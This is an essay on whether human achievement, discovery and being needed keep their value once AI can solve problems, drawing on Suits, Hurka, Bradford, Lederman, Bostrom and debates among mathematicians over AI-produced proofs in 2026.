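Scoring robots by how close they end up to the exit fails if the maze is deceptive. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end three metres from the exit, while another stops nine metres away, in the long corridor that leads there. Goal-directed search keeps copying the robot in the dead end. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and scores a robot by how far it ends up from the nearest places where other robots have stopped. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there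 no longer scores well, but the robot in the corridor does because it has reached somewhere new. A copy that gets a little further along the corridor also scores well, and eventually one reaches the exit.

In the harder of the two main mazes, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts and goal-directed search in only 3. But when the outer wall was incomplete and robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search usually failed too. Ignoring the goal therefore helps when the route first leads away from it and there are not too many other places to go, but in an open field a robot should head straight for the exit.

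The explorer in these experiments was a program, so exploring without a goal doesn't require human curiosity. People did have to decide what counted as new, in this case a new final position. In medicine or art, almost everything is new in some trivial way, so an explorer also needs to judge what is interesting. Machines may be able to do that too. In 2023, Stanley, Lehman and two colleagues used language models to choose interesting tasks for an AI agent to practise, and it learned more than agents that chose tasks without this help. If machines' choices turn out to be too similar, people with odd interests may still find things that machines miss. That would be a reason to keep people exploring, but only until somebody builds machines that make more varied choices.

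### Unnecessary obstacles

The Canadian philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of activities that people deliberately make harder than they need to be. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he summarizes his four-part definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

| Part of the definition | A 400-metre runner | A climber | A mathematician who won't look up a known proof |
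|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that makes sense apart from the game | Getting past the finishing line | Standing on the summit | Knowing a proof |
| Limited means of reaching it | Running round the track | Hands, feet and rope | Her own thinking |
| Rules that exclude easier means | No cutting across the grass | No helicopter | No asking an AI model |
| Accepting the rules for the sake of the activity | She wants to race | She wants to climb | She wants to work it out |

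Someone who walks up the mountain only because she can't afford the helicopter isn't playing a game in this sense, since she would gladly avoid the obstacle.

Suits imagines a utopia in which machines meet every need and computers hold the answer to every scientific question. He thinks people there would have nothing left to do but play games. One inhabitant, William Seeker, wants to make discoveries, and he still can if he refuses to look up the answers, as a crossword solver ignores the solution on the back page.

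In *Games and the Good* (2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even if the goal is as trivial as getting a ball into a hole. Difficult activities often require a person to fit many steps into one plan. A chess player, for example, might give up a pawn to open a line for her rook to join an attack on the king. Hurka argues that carrying out a complex plan is better than winning a coin toss, just as grasping a law that explains many facts is better than knowing one isolated fact.

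Gwen Bradford puts more weight on effort in *Achievement* (2015). She argues that an achievement must be difficult, meaning that it takes intense effort, and that the person must succeed through competence rather than luck. She values this effort because it exercises the will, which she considers a central human capacity.

The two accounts may differ on how much a superintelligence achieves when it finds a proof of a thousand connected steps in one minute. The machine may have achieved as much as a mathematician who needed a year if complexity is what counts, but very little if effort is what counts and the machine makes none. The mathematician's year of work keeps its value on both accounts, because that value doesn't depend on what someone else could have done.

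Difficulty isn't always good, though. A surgeon who operated with her weaker hand for the challenge would be doing something harder and much worse.

### The climber and the theorem

A climber reaches a summit after nine hours, and a helicopter lands a passenger beside her after ten minutes. They see the same view. The helicopter would have saved her most of a day if she wanted only the view, but it would have been no use if she wanted to climb the mountain. People have kept climbing Everest since a helicopter landed on its summit in 2005.

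Artificial difficulty is worth having only when nothing more important depends on a quick result. If a walker stranded at the top needed insulin, anyone who carried it up on foot for the sake of the challenge would be behaving like the surgeon.

The worth of a discovery is harder to judge when a machine could have made it in a minute. A mathematician who spends a year proving a theorem has planned and struggled as much as any climber. But she probably also meant to give other people something they lacked, and for that purpose it matters whether a machine could have supplied it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a mathematician's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if she did it by hand. The mathematician would keep the credit for choosing the problem, for instance, or for inventing a new concept.

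This is a sensible way to judge what a paper adds to research, but it doesn't measure what the year was worth to her. It also matters whether anyone was waiting for the theorem. If engineers needed it to check a bridge design, refusing to ask the machine would be like carrying the insulin on foot. If nobody needed it, she could enjoy the problem as Seeker does.

The Victorian mathematician William Shanks, whose story the philosopher Harvey Lederman tells in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, falls between these cases. Shanks calculated pi to 707 decimal places by hand, although nearly 200 of them were wrong, and spent years on a table of reciprocals that a machine could have produced in a day by the 1940s. He had no quicker method to refuse, so he wasn't playing a game. Mathematicians may soon be doing much of their work only because they want to, and no longer because nobody else can.

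### What mathematicians want from mathematics

The worth of human effort became a pressing question in 2026, as AI solved dozens of problems that mathematicians had hoped to solve themselves. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, Howlett called that week perhaps the most consequential in the history of mathematics.

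The medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. When a machine supplies the answer, people may not have learned anything yet. The medallists fear that a flood of such answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

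Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explains that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. AI takes away the goal of the second group. He didn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that they had the wrong temperament.

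Gowers does agree that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those differences grow by 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He noticed that repeated subtraction ends in a constant for every power. He didn't prove the theorem, and Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. But when Gowers later studied differences in class, he understood them much better because he had discovered the pattern himself.

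The medallists' argument also implies a criticism of how mathematicians reward one another. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Levent Doğan points out that universities have long judged people by their publications, so blaming machines for producing results efficiently is strange. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly argues that theorems were always a residue of mathematical work, but that the field's economics were based on treating them as its product long before AI.

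### The dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes announcement also started a quarrel about whose ideas OpenAI had used. Hong (2026) reports on the Korean news site iNews24 that thousands of AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Shortly before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published related results, also with help from AI. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing about their work and imitated an unusual approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denies having had access to his research.

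Even if the point of mathematics is understanding, there are reasons to care who had an idea first. Credit helps young mathematicians get jobs, and taking someone's idea without acknowledgement is unfair whatever the idea is for. Credit also identifies who is responsible for an argument. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, restates the norm that authors should understand their own proofs and check them personally. A company that publishes a proof none of its staff can follow doesn't meet that standard.

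Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want the profession to abandon its "ownership culture", which centres on priority and publication records. They want departments to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations when hiring. This fits the medallists' view of what mathematics is for, because a conversation can reveal how well someone understands a theorem, regardless of who proved it first. Hiring this way would also take far more time than counting papers, and might favour people who talk well.

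### Could machines understand better too?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can be certain a result is true without understanding it. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the proof, and might still not know why the hypothesis is true.

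In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) finds that AI models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions to people. Their proofs may contain important new ideas, but they are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. This gap may not last, and Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems while staying weak at the rest of mathematics.

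People's understanding was never complete either. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in the other response to the medallists, notes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. An extreme case is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In November 2026, the start-up Axiom Math used AI to translate the proof into a form that a computer could check, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

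A superintelligence could probably understand mathematics better than people do, but if people's own understanding matters, no machine can have it for them, just as nobody can exercise on someone else's behalf. Cohn argues that even the best tutor can't give a passive student a deep understanding. A superintelligence might write a wonderful textbook, but students would still have to work through it. Sasha Mudd, writing in Prospect, also values the process of learning apart from what it produces, partly because it teaches people to tolerate frustration and uncertainty.

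Cohn also makes the more practical argument that people who lack understanding often can't tell which question they need to ask, so giving them answers won't help much. That is a good reason for a society to keep human experts today, but it would be weaker if a superintelligence could work out what people needed to know better than they or the experts could.

András Juhász argues in *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. A student can still learn from a problem that a machine has solved, as long as she doesn't look at the answer too soon.

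### The loss of discovery

Lederman grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He now dreads that AI may make all the remaining discoveries, because "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again." But he has come to doubt that being first matters in itself. Lederman argues that if we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering.

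The example is persuasive about being first, but Fleming was still needed because the aliens hadn't told anyone on Earth. A superintelligence presumably would tell us, so it could take away Fleming's chance to help as well as his place in history.

Lederman recognises this as a separate and more serious loss. He thinks meeting other people's needs is good in itself, so a world where machines met all of them would lack something ours has. He still thinks such a world could be much better overall. He compares his feelings to those of people in an Italian mountain valley where the local dialects are dying out, along with their words for chestnuts at each stage of preparation. The old people have reason to grieve, but they don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

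### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. Machines might do all the paid work, leaving people free for their families and hobbies, or they might make most unpaid effort unnecessary as well. For example, a pill could keep people fit without exercise. Lederman describes Bostrom's most troubling case, in which a robot with endless patience would raise a child better than her parents could, so the parents would be selfish to insist on raising her themselves. Lederman isn't convinced, because the value of caring for one another in small ways might outweigh the drawback of doing it less well.

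Bostrom suggests that people could still have purposes if they adopted goals that required their own effort, or gave such goals to one another. If a man wants a scarf knitted by his sister, no machine can make it for him. His wish gives her a reason to knit that she didn't have to invent. That reason would be less convincing if he had no interest in scarves and had asked only to keep her busy.

Vallor objects to the way of thinking that makes people look redundant. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and Vallor complains that this definition leaves out everything without a market price. She writes that anyone who treats playing with their child as a problem to be solved efficiently is doing it wrong.

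Her example also shows that impractical activities don't have to be difficult. A father pushing his daughter on a swing has no goal and no great obstacle. Suits wouldn't call it a game, and neither Hurka's account nor Bradford's explains why it is a good way to spend an afternoon. A machine that pushed the swing more smoothly would not make the afternoon much better. But a nurse who wanted her work to make a difference to patients would find limited comfort in Vallor's point, even if she never defined herself by her work alone.

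In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk given at Google DeepMind in July, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts "a surfeit of meaning" for a long time to come, because people will have to rebuild every institution around AI. He notes that Americans took 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He expects many jobs in collecting data, taking part in experiments and helping other countries adopt AI. He also thinks people will continue to value philosophy and songs partly because a human made them.

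Cowen's evidence is mostly his own experience, and some of what he describes sounds more tiring than meaningful. He works harder than before, and says young people will have to do the same to avoid falling behind. His forecast also concerns the transition. He allows that in the very distant future people may end up playing the flute and petting sheep, which is closer to the situation Bostrom has in mind.

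One of Cowen's examples could outlast the transition, however. He expects people to keep debating which institutions have legitimate authority, even if AI could debate it better. A town that handed every decision to a machine might be better run, but its people would no longer govern themselves, because self-government requires them to make the decisions, even if they make them badly.

### Being needed

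Many people would find artificial challenges a poor substitute for being needed. Jason Polak, a reader who replied to Lederman's essay, thinks it hopeless to expect most people to find real meaning in life without goals beyond games. Suits raises a similar doubt at the end of his book. The inhabitants of his utopia come to feel that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and that long-solved scientific problems need solving again.

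There is some evidence for this pessimism. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before but borrowed only about half as many library books. But they were also very poor and surrounded by others in the same position, so the study can't show how people would live if they lost their work and kept their income. Another of Lederman's readers, who has been retired for more than four years, says he is happy with films, books and video games and doesn't look for meaning. Nobody knows how many people would be content like him.

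Games can't make up for every loss. Go has no practical purpose for a machine to take over, yet Lee Sedol retired after losing to AlphaGo, explaining that even the best human player would now face an opponent that nobody could beat. He could have kept playing, but he had lost the chance to be the best, and new rules wouldn't give it back.

Still, the wish to be needed can't justify keeping other people in need, just as the value of compassion can't justify preserving disease. Lederman calls it a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of suffering because it takes away someone's chance to be a hero. At most, the wish gives people a reason to grieve for lost work and to look for other ways to be useful to one another.

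Impractical pursuits could themselves give people some ways to be needed. A string quartet can't rehearse without its viola player, and the other three may want her rather than a machine that plays better. Her playing could still feel worthwhile even if a critic called the need for it artificial because nobody has to have a quartet. Nobody has to have restaurants either, and cooks don't usually think their work is pointless.

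But the viola player is needed only because the others want her company. Ordinary work has made people needed whether or not anyone liked them. A bad-tempered plumber is welcome when a pipe bursts, but if a machine could fix it, people would need another reason to want him around.
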